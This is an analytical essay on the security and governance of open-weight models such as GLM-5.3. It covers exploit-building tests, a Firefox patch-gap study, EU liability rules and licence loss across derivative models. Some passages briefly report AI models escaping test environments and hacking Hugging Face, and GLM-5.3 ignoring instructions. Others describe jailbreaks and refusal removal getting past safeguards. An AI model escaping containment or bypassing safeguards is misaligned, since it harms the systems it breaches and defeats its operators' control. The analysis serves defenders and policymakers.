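The Interconnects article *GLM-5.3: How Chinese labs keep stride with the frontier* praises some of Z.ai's precautions but concludes that such safety work "barely matters" if the weights will be released anyway. If Z.ai did not publish such a model, someone else would, and attackers get its capabilities as soon as the least careful developer releases them. Models with these capabilities are also getting smaller, which makes them easier to run and modify. Interconnects therefore wants governments or industry coalitions to prepare software makers for the change, since no single company can do it.

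The numbers support much of this argument. AISI measured a lag of 131 to 204 days for GLM-5.2 in hacking, so another 14 days would have given defenders only 7% to 11% more time. Z.ai also had those two weeks to improve its safeguards, but most of them are ones that a downloader doesn't receive or can remove.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests instead that the alarm may have been exaggerated, because Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target in the government tests. If so, even two weeks may have been unnecessary. But GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3, so Kimi K3's failures are not very reassuring about GLM-5.3.

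Wagner, whose employer has worked with Z.ai, considers the delay a sign that Chinese developers are getting better at managing the risks of open weights. According to Interconnects, Chinese companies keep up with American ones largely because they release models within days of finishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. For a company that depends on speed, lengthening the delay from three days with GLM-5.2 to 14 with GLM-5.3 is a real concession, even if two weeks of exclusive sales made up for part of it.

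Later decisions by other Chinese developers are consistent with a change in practice. In October, Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before launching it, and in December, DeepSeek's policy required separate approvals for hosting a model and publishing its weights. Both companies may have had other reasons, such as pressure from regulators, so it is hard to say how much Z.ai's example contributed.

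The delay would set the most useful precedent if it established that developers must present evidence before they publish weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for opening models only when there is credible evidence that the developer can effectively mitigate the risks. Z.ai did not publicly meet that standard with GLM-5.3, because it announced a review and a date but no findings. OpenAI set a better example in this respect when it postponed gpt-oss, since outsiders could read what the company had tested and dispute its conclusions. Z.ai cannot reverse its decision on GLM-5.3, but it could still publish what its reviewers and security partners found, including whether they tried to retrain the model.

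## What public weights give to attackers and to defenders

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, criminals can download them as easily as network defenders can. In July 2026, a group of technology companies and the head of Anthropic publicly disagreed about which side gains more.

### The letter and the reply

NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of 24 July 2026, has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. They accept that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers use advanced AI too, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. They add that open models let many separate teams find and repair flaws. They consider reliance on closed models a risk in itself, because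 everyone then depends on a few systems that can fail in ways outsiders can't see.

In a reply that Anthropic published within days, Dario Amodei accepts that open weights can strengthen competition and give customers more control, but he thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His main example is biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone make a pandemic weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case, and he cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. He wants to settle such questions by testing models before release.

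The letter's central argument doesn't justify public weights on its own, because defenders can get comparable models through vetted programmes such as Project Glasswing. The argument is much stronger for small security teams and volunteer programmers who aren't invited into such programmes. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai made this case when it launched GLM-5.3.

Laboratory tests can show what a model can do, and incident reports can show what attackers have done with it. Neither gives the release's net effect on security, which is the difference between the harm with the release and the harm that would have occurred without it. Researchers have measured laboratory ability fairly well, but they have only scattered reports of misuse and have not measured the net effect.

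### Hacking ability in the laboratory

SaferAI, an AI safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and it refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, so the comparison with that model is incomplete.

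CAISI found that GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how the request was worded. The model refused most of 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to attack a system. These tasks came with no stated malicious purpose, and a real attacker has no reason to state one.

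UK AISI and CAISI say the simulated company network that Kimi K3 once took over is easier to attack than a real one. It has no active defenders or defensive software, the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm, and the designers built in a route to the end. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain.

GLM-5.3 is considerably stronger. The security research firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That result doesn't show how reliably the model succeeds. An attacker who can retry unnoticed may need only one success, but on a closely watched network, failed attempts could reveal the attack. In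 separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which is a problem for defenders too, because a security team that lets a model work on live systems needs it to stay within the limits it is given.

Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 56, according to Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* If both models had 410 attempts, their success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Their ExploitBench scores are also within three points of each other, though Z.ai tested one model and CAISI the other. Anyone could therefore download a model roughly as good at building exploits as Mythos Preview less than five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too risky for general release.

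Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This difference matters most for people who use a hosted copy or don't know how to remove a model's refusals.

Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to malicious actors, and that defenders can benefit from it too. The tests support the claim about availability, but they don't show how many attackers use the model or what they achieve with it. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so outside confirmation is useful. CAISI's own assessment of 17 September also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

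Open models also make each attempt cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. Low prices help both criminals who want to try many targets and maintainers who want to check every file in a project.

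### The Firefox study

Open-source projects publish their code, usually including fixes that will go into the next update. A fix can reveal the flaw it corrects, and users remain vulnerable until the update reaches them, an interval known as the patch gap. Exploiting it used to take a lot of time and skill. Anthropic showed that AI had changed this by using Mythos Preview to build 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes and 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public.

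*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study that tested whether GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, could do this. The researchers gave it only information that was available when each Firefox version came out, and up to 48 hours to produce an exploit. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to receive a file from their computer. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

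The six out of six can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 8 out of 18, because the first figure counts Firefox releases and Anthropic's counts individual repairs. A release contains many repairs, and an attacker needs only one that leads to a usable flaw.

The $1,000 is the cost of repeating the attack once the preparation is done. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. The six successful attacks account for only about $6,000 of that. The researchers designed the study to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but such a hacker might struggle to pay for the preparation or do it alone. A criminal group could spread that cost over many releases or sell the finished setup to others.

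The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second flaw, which was not yet public. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the Firefox release of 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder. The team also spent around $100,000 on unsuccessful attacks against Google's Chrome browser, so the result doesn't apply to all browsers. Ament and colleagues warn that attacks on Chrome might still succeed with better prompts or a stronger model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

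For defenders, the main consequence is how little time they have. For a user who eventually installs the update, the period of exposure is roughly

days exposed = days from public repair to release + days until the user installs it − days needed to build an exploit

Users are safe from an exploit built from a public fix if they install the update before the exploit is ready. Suppose a fix becomes public seven days before the update is released, and a user installs the update two days after its release. An exploit that takes a month to build arrives too late. One that takes 48 hours leaves the user exposed for seven days, and one that takes 12 hours leaves the user exposed for 8.5 days. Most of the added danger comes from cutting the build time from weeks to days, and cutting it further adds little.

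Defenders can't slow the attacker's model, but they can shorten the other two intervals. If the project in the example kept its repair private until one day before the release, users would be exposed to the 48-hour exploit for one day instead of seven. Those who installed the update at once wouldn't be exposed at all. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security repairs private until they are ready to ship and moving them from test versions to the final release faster. They also advise against publishing several repairs at once if attackers could combine the flaws. Firefox and Chrome already release updates every week, which may not be fast enough. Organisations that must test each update before installing it, such as hospitals, can remain exposed much longer.

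The researchers used GLM-5.3 through paid APIs, and no provider, including Z.ai, blocked the work. They described it as a security exercise, and an attacker could make the same claim. A host with better monitoring might have noticed the activity, so the study partly shows a weakness in hosted services. Publishing the weights makes that weakness harder to fix, because an attacker blocked by one host can switch to another or run the model privately.

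### Defenders who use open models

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) mentions this among several recent cases of AI agents breaking into outside systems. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself.

The case illustrates several advantages of an open model in an emergency. Investigators have to examine malicious code and reconstruct what the intruder did, and a hosted model's safeguards may block this work as if it were an attack. SaferAI's experience with Opus 4.7 shows how extensive such refusals can be. Records of a breach may also contain passwords or customers' data, and an organisation that runs the model itself can keep these in-house. Hugging Face had a further reason to be cautious about OpenAI's service, because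 using it would have meant sending evidence to the company whose models had broken in.

An investigator's model also has to read files that the attacker wrote, and these may contain instructions meant to take control of it. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When CAISI used software to develop new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 seemed to resist them for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading US models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities.

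Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Delangue's argument is stronger for defences that others can copy quickly, such as a filter that a software company installs for all its customers, than for those that require each organisation to replace old equipment or train its own staff. The Hugging Face case doesn't settle the disagreement, because nobody knows how the investigation would have gone with a different model.

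Open-weight developers also use their own models for defence. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it disclosed 2,436 vulnerabilities, some of which human reviewers had missed for about 40 years. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) describes 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, whereas Axios describes more than 1,000 as critical or high. If SC Media is right, fewer needed urgent repair than Axios's figure suggests, perhaps far fewer.

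Z.ai found these flaws before it published GLM-5.3's weights, and Project Glasswing's defenders found theirs with a closed model. These results show that capable AI helps defenders, but not that defenders need public weights. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities, and maintainers can benefit from it without downloading the weights.

Public weights add most for defenders who can't use hosted models, for instance because their code is secret or the hosted model refuses the work. They also help people who can't afford the alternatives. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out that some British firms can't pay what the largest American AI companies charge. There are few figures on what any of these groups have achieved with downloaded models, since repairs made with a private copy, like attacks, leave little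 public trace.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

There is much less public evidence of misuse than laboratory evidence. Axios reports that people on criminal forums were discussing GLM-5.2 soon after it came out. This shows interest, but people on such forums may only be repeating news or advertising tools that don't work.

Axios reported that the security company Dream found attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. An agent is a program that directs a model and carries out the model's commands, and the same program can often run with either an open or a closed model. Calling the agents open-source therefore doesn't establish that the attackers used downloaded weights, let alone which ones.

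Accidents can be easier to trace. Independent researchers reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment, and they knew which model was involved because they were running it. Such incidents are about how well an operator can contain a model, not what criminals do with it. Serious incidents can also happen without public weights, as in the Hugging Face breach, where the intruding models were closed.

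By 6 October, 39 days after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Nathan Lambert points this out in an Interconnects article, which Blanco summarises, and considers it evidence against calls to ban open models. It counts against a prediction of immediate disaster, but 39 days is a short time for an attack to be planned, carried out, discovered and fully investigated.

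Attribution is also much harder with open weights. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of criminals and spies who used Claude for hacking. It could do this because it hosts Claude and can search the requests it receives. When attackers run a model on their own machines, no host has a record of their requests. Investigators may have to rely on traces in the attackers' programs, a seized server or a confession. So closed models would probably appear more often in public reports even if attackers used open and closed models equally often.

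For this reason, a count of known cases can't show which kind of model causes more harm. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects private models to be especially useful to organised crime. He argues that no single task holds back most of this criminal economy, but that an AI agent could speed up many tasks at once. One person could then supervise a team of agents as they break into networks and spread through them. This might first show up as more break-ins of a familiar kind, which would give investigators little reason to suspect a particular model.

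### What the biology evidence can show

Amodei's argument about biology requires that models give attackers substantial help and that defenders be unable to respond quickly. The second claim is easier to accept. A software company can release a patch overnight, but developing, testing, manufacturing and delivering a vaccine involves physical work that a better model can speed up only partly.

The evidence for the first part comes mostly from question-and-answer tests, such as SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2. CAISI found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models and gave more detailed answers, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. A long answer full of mistakes would count as compliance but might mislead an attacker.

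A laboratory trial gives stronger evidence of a model's practical help than any written test, because laboratory work also depends on manual skill, patience and noticing when something has gone wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

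A trial can find no statistically significant difference even when the models had an effect. Suppose researchers split 153 people into two nearly equal groups, and 10% of the unassisted group succeed. The groups' success rates would have to differ by about 10 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. If AI help raised success from 10% to 15%, a trial of this size would usually miss the increase, even though 50% more people would succeed. A modest effect could matter if very large numbers of people had access to the model, though few of them would want to cause harm.

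The trial is weaker evidence about later models. GLM-5.2 already matched a closed model released months after those in the trial, and several stronger open-weight models have followed. Better answers may not help much if novices fail mainly because they lack laboratory practice. But a later model might overcome part of that problem, for example by recognising a mistake in a photograph and explaining how to correct it. Only a new trial with current models could show which is true.

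The trial also left out people with training. A biologist who already has the manual skills might benefit from advice that a novice can't use. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It doesn't refute Amodei's concern about "sufficiently capable" models, and no public evidence shows that current open-weight models have reached that level.

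### When better tools help both sides

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* gives the best argument that hacking will turn out differently from biology. Attackers have long had an advantage because they can spend months looking for a single flaw, while defenders have to find all of them. If AI makes every flaw easy to find, defenders can find and repair them too. Mozilla bases this on its work with Mythos Preview, which matched the best human researchers. Mozilla has seen no AI-discovered flaw that an elite human could not have found.

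A simple model shows when this argument works. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws. Over some period, attackers and defenders each have the same chance p of finding any given flaw, and they search independently. Defenders manage to repair a share r of the flaws they find before anyone uses them. The expected number of flaws that attackers can use is then

usable flaws = 100 × p × (1 − r × p)

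| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | If they repair half | If they repair none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 | 90 |

Better tools first make security worse and then better if defenders repair everything they find, but the danger keeps rising if they repair only half. The first result fits Mozilla's view that the present is alarming but the future favours defenders. The last column resembles the situation Amodei fears in biology, where a defender may fully understand a threat and still have no quick remedy.

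In practice, two people who use the same AI model are likely to find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders if they search first. This is an argument for giving defenders access before a wider release. The theoretical model also leaves out attackers who find flaws by studying defenders' repairs, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. These repairs help attackers until users install the update.

Both July positions could therefore be right about different defenders. The same release may help a browser company that finds its own flaws and updates users automatically, but harm a hospital with old software. Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence. To measure it, researchers would need records of successful attacks, the models involved and repair times, from before and after a release. They would also have to separate the effect of public weights from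 that of closed models, which improved during the same months.

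## Who can be held responsible after release

When someone misuses a hosted model, investigators can ask one company for its records, and that company can close the account. A downloaded model may pass through several organisations before it reaches the person who causes harm, and the last of them may keep no records. Laws, licences and technical tracing each cover part of this chain.

### From developer to user

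Suppose a developer publishes a model on Hugging Face. A second company fine-tunes it and uploads the result, a hosting company sells access to that version, and a software firm builds an application on it.

| Who | What they can see | What they can stop | What they may have to answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own tests, public derivatives, reports from others | Publication, and later versions | Testing and documentation before release |
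| Download platform | Uploads, download counts, uploaders' accounts | Downloads from its own site | How it handles illegal uploads it knows about |
| Company that adapts the model | Its training examples and tests | Its own version, until it publishes it | The changes it made, and the licence terms |
| Host | Requests and answers, if it keeps them | A request, a customer, the whole service | The service it sells |
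| Application maker | How people use its product | Features, tools and user accounts | Harm from a faulty product |
| End user | Their own use | Their own use | Crimes and careless use |

An attacker with enough hardware can download the original model, remove its refusals and run it privately. Because the attacker does all of this alone, no other developer or hosting provider has a chance to notice the misuse.

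In its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), the non-profit Partnership on AI recommends dividing responsibility among the companies that train, adapt, host and build on open models. This matches each company's duties to what it controls, but it also lets each company blame the next. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't settled who is responsible when someone modifies a published model to cause harm.

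The developer of a closed model often hosts it too. The developer doesn't always spot misuse, but a regulator knows which company to question.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their providers in August 2026. A provider is the organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, even if it gives the weights away.

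The EU AI Act gives model providers four basic duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open models are exempt from the first two duties but must still meet the other two. Those based outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative there.

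To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and pass on the model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require some users to obtain a separate commercial licence. Willison (2026) quotes a clause in Kimi K3's licence that requires an agreement with Moonshot before certain commercial uses, including uses of derivatives. GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review for the largest companies that sell access. Either condition could disqualify the developer from the exemption, even though anyone can download both models.

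The exemption also ends when a model poses systemic risk, meaning that its abilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. The provider must then evaluate the model, run adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, although this last duty means little once the weights are public. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) notes that an EU-endorsed code of practice describes safety and security practices for such models.

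The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

GLM-5.3 uses about 39 billion parameters per token, so by this estimate a model of its design would reach the threshold after about 43 trillion training tokens. An efficient model could therefore come close to the frontier without being presumed to pose a systemic risk. The Commission can still classify it as one on other grounds, including its abilities and number of users.

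Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines suggest treating a change as significant if it used more than a third as much computation as the original training. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

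This test works better for modifications by large companies than for the most dangerous small modifications. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it, so the person who does it would stay far below the threshold. Because the numerical test is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that the modification significantly changed the systemic risk, but it would first have to find the person responsible.

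The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the EU market. Such an order ends access to a hosted service. If the weights have been published, it can stop official downloads and put pressure on European hosts, but private copies keep working.

### A company that fine-tunes GLM-5.3

A hypothetical Dutch company sells software to repair technicians. It downloads GLM-5.3, fine-tunes it on 200 million tokens of manuals and repair reports, and offers the result as a paid assistant on its own servers.

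The company should start with the licence. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, warns that open-weight licences increasingly contain custom terms. Some restrict commercial use or the number of users, require the product to display the model's name, or forbid using the model's answers to train a competitor. GLM-5.3's extra condition applies only to companies with more than $10 billion in revenue, so this company can go ahead.

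Next, the company checks whether it has become a model provider. Its fine-tuning used about 6 × 39 billion × 200 million = 4.7 × 10¹⁹ calculations. Even the lowest substitute threshold, a third of 10²³, is about 700 times higher, and the company would have to train on roughly 142 billion tokens to reach it. It therefore almost certainly doesn't have a model provider's duties, but it still has some duties as the maker of an AI system, such as making sure users know they are dealing with AI. If it sold the same model for sorting job applications, it would also have to consider the Act's rules for high-risk uses, which depend on the purpose, not the amount of training.

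Suppose the assistant tells a technician to open a valve that is still under pressure, and the technician is injured. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, the technician would have to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. The company might want Z.ai to share the cost, but GLM-5.3's licence is almost identical to the MIT licence, which offers software without warranty.

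The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A developer that publishes free weights partly to attract paying customers might not qualify for this exclusion, and courts will have to decide which releases count as commercial. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that liability law make commercial distributors of open-weight models bear a proportionate share of responsibility for foreseeable harm.

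If a customer uses the assistant to write malicious software, the company can still find the requests and close the account, because it hosts the model. It loses this ability if it publishes its fine-tuned version, and someone could remove the refusals and upload the result anonymously. Neither the Dutch company nor the anonymous uploader would be the provider of the dangerous version under the computation test, and Z.ai did not make that version.

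### Licence terms fade as models are copied

Developers who want to limit harmful uses often write the limits into the licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined 500 leading models and found that 61.4% had permissive licences and 17.8% had custom licences with rules on acceptable use. Another 3.4% were Google's Gemma models, which come with a separate use policy. Adding a use policy to a standard permissive licence creates a legal conflict, because the licence already grants broad rights without those limits.

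The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) defends a Japanese project's choice of a standard licence with no use restrictions. It argues that people who intend to misuse a model may ignore the licence, while responsible users bear the burden of complying. This argument is persuasive when applied to criminals, but a restriction can still influence a business that knows about it and has lawyers and a reputation to protect.

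Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, tested how often that knowledge survives. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and found 1,033,781 links between a model and one derived from it. They then traced 133,812 descendants, up to ten steps away, of 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses. A fine-tuned copy is one step from its original, and a compressed version of that copy is two.

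A program classified the licences by looking for prohibitions combined with named harms, such as surveillance or malware. It correctly classified 95% of 200 licences that the researchers had labelled and checked. On the fitted curve, the share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps, falling to about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could work out from public information which restrictions applied. This was possible for only 38% of models one step from the original. The share rose above half at some of the next few steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call seven steps the "governance horizon" because fewer than a fifth of models at that distance can be checked.

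Most direct descendants already fail the check, so the problem is less distant than that name makes it sound. Losing the terms at the first step probably affects far more users than the collapse at the seventh. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that only 7% of downloads go to models that have been through two or more rounds of derivation.

People drop licence restrictions slightly more often when they merge a restricted model with an unrestricted one. The merged model carried a permissive licence in 6.6% of cases, compared with 4.5% when all the classified parents were restricted. Other differences between older and newer models may explain part of this gap.

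Xu and colleagues compared these results with PyPI, the main library of Python software. They scored licences from 0 for fully permissive to 1 for the strict GPL, which requires derived programs to keep the same terms. Among packages that depended on GPL software, the average score fell to 0.42 after two steps and stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. A Python package normally lists the other packages it needs, whereas a fine-tuned model can run without a record of its parent. The two measures differ, so the comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

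More licence terms disappear when programmers build applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that 0.4% of use-restricted machine-learning licences kept their terms at this stage, compared with 25.3% of GPL-type licences. People neglect even the simple conditions of permissive licences. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found both the licence text and the copyright notice in 3.2% of models labelled permissive.

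A restriction in a model's licence may still be legally binding on people who use a derivative, even if the derivative's licence omits it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found derivatives labelled with the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, whose parent models had licences forbidding it. A company that trusts such a label may be selling something it has no right to sell. The study covered only publicly visible information on one platform at one time, and did not examine whether a court would enforce the original terms.

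They also simulated two rules that Hugging Face could adopt. Under the first, models with no clear licence would inherit their parents' terms. Applied to fewer than half of those models, this rule left the horizon at seven steps, partly because many models have no ancestor with clear terms. Under the second, every model had to declare its terms, with a restrictive licence as the default if no ancestor had clear terms. Applied to three-quarters of the unclear models, this rule moved the horizon to about 20 steps on average, though runs ranged from 8 to more than 30. The default makes a model easy to classify, but it may impose restrictions that no developer chose.

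### Tracing copies and moderating platforms

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible tokens into two halves, and the software slightly favours one half whenever it picks a token. A 200-token text without the watermark contains about 100 tokens from the favoured half, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A text with 140 is 5.7 standard deviations above the average, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

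On a hosted service, the host adds the watermark to the model's text, and the user can't switch it off. Someone who runs a downloaded model can use software that doesn't add it. A developer can instead train the watermark into the weights, but Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning or editing the weights can remove it. Paraphrasing the text can weaken either kind of watermark.

Fingerprinting identifies the model itself. A developer can plant a signal in the weights, or a researcher can compare an unknown model with known ones to infer its parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) uses fingerprinting to fill in missing records and looks for licence conflicts in a model's ancestry, such as a derivative that omits the use restrictions its parent's licence requires it to pass on.

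Even a perfect fingerprint identifies only the model, not the person who used it. If investigators established that an attacker had used GLM-5.3, they would still have to find the attacker among everyone who had downloaded it or received a copy. A host's account records are much more useful for identifying a person. Fingerprints are better suited to commercial disputes, such as finding out whether a large cloud company is selling GLM-5.3 under another name without the required review. Tse and colleagues consider watermarks and fingerprints worthwhile because they make anonymous misuse harder, even though a determined person can defeat both.

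Xu and colleagues suggest attaching signed licence records to the weights, or having platforms keep a register of which model came from which. This could help honest companies that lose track of a model's history, but it wouldn't stop someone from stripping the record and sharing the file privately. Nobody has yet tried it across an ecosystem of this size.

Platforms have more direct control. Hugging Face can reject an upload, remove a page, or require a declared licence, and it already lets developers ask for users' contact details before a download. Tse and colleagues regard platforms and the companies that deploy models as the main points of control after release, and mention identity checks as one option. A platform could also make the thousands of pages for models without guardrails, described earlier, harder to find.

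Removing the pages that host models without refusals would mostly affect casual users, because skilled ones can alter the original themselves or find a copy elsewhere. It would also affect researchers who need these models for safety tests. A platform could offer them to registered users only, but it would have to decide who counts as a researcher. Identity checks on every near-frontier download would be a bigger change, and people could get around them once one copy leaked.

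### The United States: from watching to proposed bans

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on technology policy, recommended against restricting the open weights then available, which were far less capable than GLM-5.3. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *NTIA Report Reveals Support for Open AI Models*, the agency wanted the government to focus on understanding and managing the risks.

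An export rule of January 2025 also exempted published weights, because officials judged that their benefits currently outweighed the risks, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong (not the 2026 paper with almost the same title). The exemption covered fine-tuned versions too, if the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ calculations or 10% of the original training amount, whichever was higher. Like the EU's test, this limit would have allowed nearly every modification that took little computing. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

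After Kimi K3 launched in July 2026, the US administration considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese developers accused of training on the answers of US models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic cites reports that some officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open weights.

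The industry letter of 24 July, described in the previous section, was a response to these plans. The number of signatories has since grown from 25 to more than 250, and Axios reports that Google and OpenAI signed after first staying out. NVIDIA and the other signatories ask the government to avoid premature restrictions and to fund shared computing power, data and testing tools for startups and researchers. They want targeted laws against the unlawful copying of closed models' abilities, but not limits on distillation in general.

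Amodei didn't sign, but he also opposes a ban. He argues that a ban would bind law-abiding US businesses, and that attackers are unlikely to be among them. It would also protect companies like Anthropic from competition, which he says has never been his aim. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business.

Amodei instead proposes tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work and thinks China might agree, at least on biological weapons.

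Mandatory testing has a practical advantage over the other measures because it applies while one company still has the only copy. Much would depend on details that Amodei leaves open, such as which abilities make a model "sufficiently capable" and which test result would stop a release. A rule that treated open-weight and closed models equally would need different tests for each, because testing both only as hosted services would miss what people can do to the weights.

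Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that a US ban would leave the worldwide supply of open models to China. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to US developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. He also suggests that government agencies favour such models where it suits their work, and that closed developers sell the right to train on their models' answers. He adds that a proposal for joint safety rules would look less like an attempt to hold back Chinese companies if US companies published frontier models themselves. His plan depends on safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which developers have so far shown only in limited tests.

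When Hedlin wrote in late September, a ban was still a prediction. The November licensing rule for data-centre chips restricts Chinese developers' computing power but doesn't forbid American companies from downloading existing Chinese models. A government can do much more when one company runs the service, as the June order that took Fable 5 offline shows.

### China's framework and what might follow

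*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, written by China's national committee for cybersecurity standards (TC260) and published on 14 September 2026, calls for clear and separate safety responsibilities for developers, service providers and users. It finds faults in both open and closed models. Users can remove, weaken or get around an open model's safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy at once. Closed models have rules that outsiders can't easily see or audit and that users can't adjust.

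Tse and colleagues report that the committee also wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users what they are responsible for when they download a model, and specify prohibited uses. The framework isn't binding, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), expects regulators to use it as a standard when they supervise companies. That gives Chinese developers a reason to follow it, though a user who downloads the model in Brazil may never hear of it.

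Official concern about open models predates this version. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) had found growing worry about the abuse of open models in a Chinese plan for safety standards.

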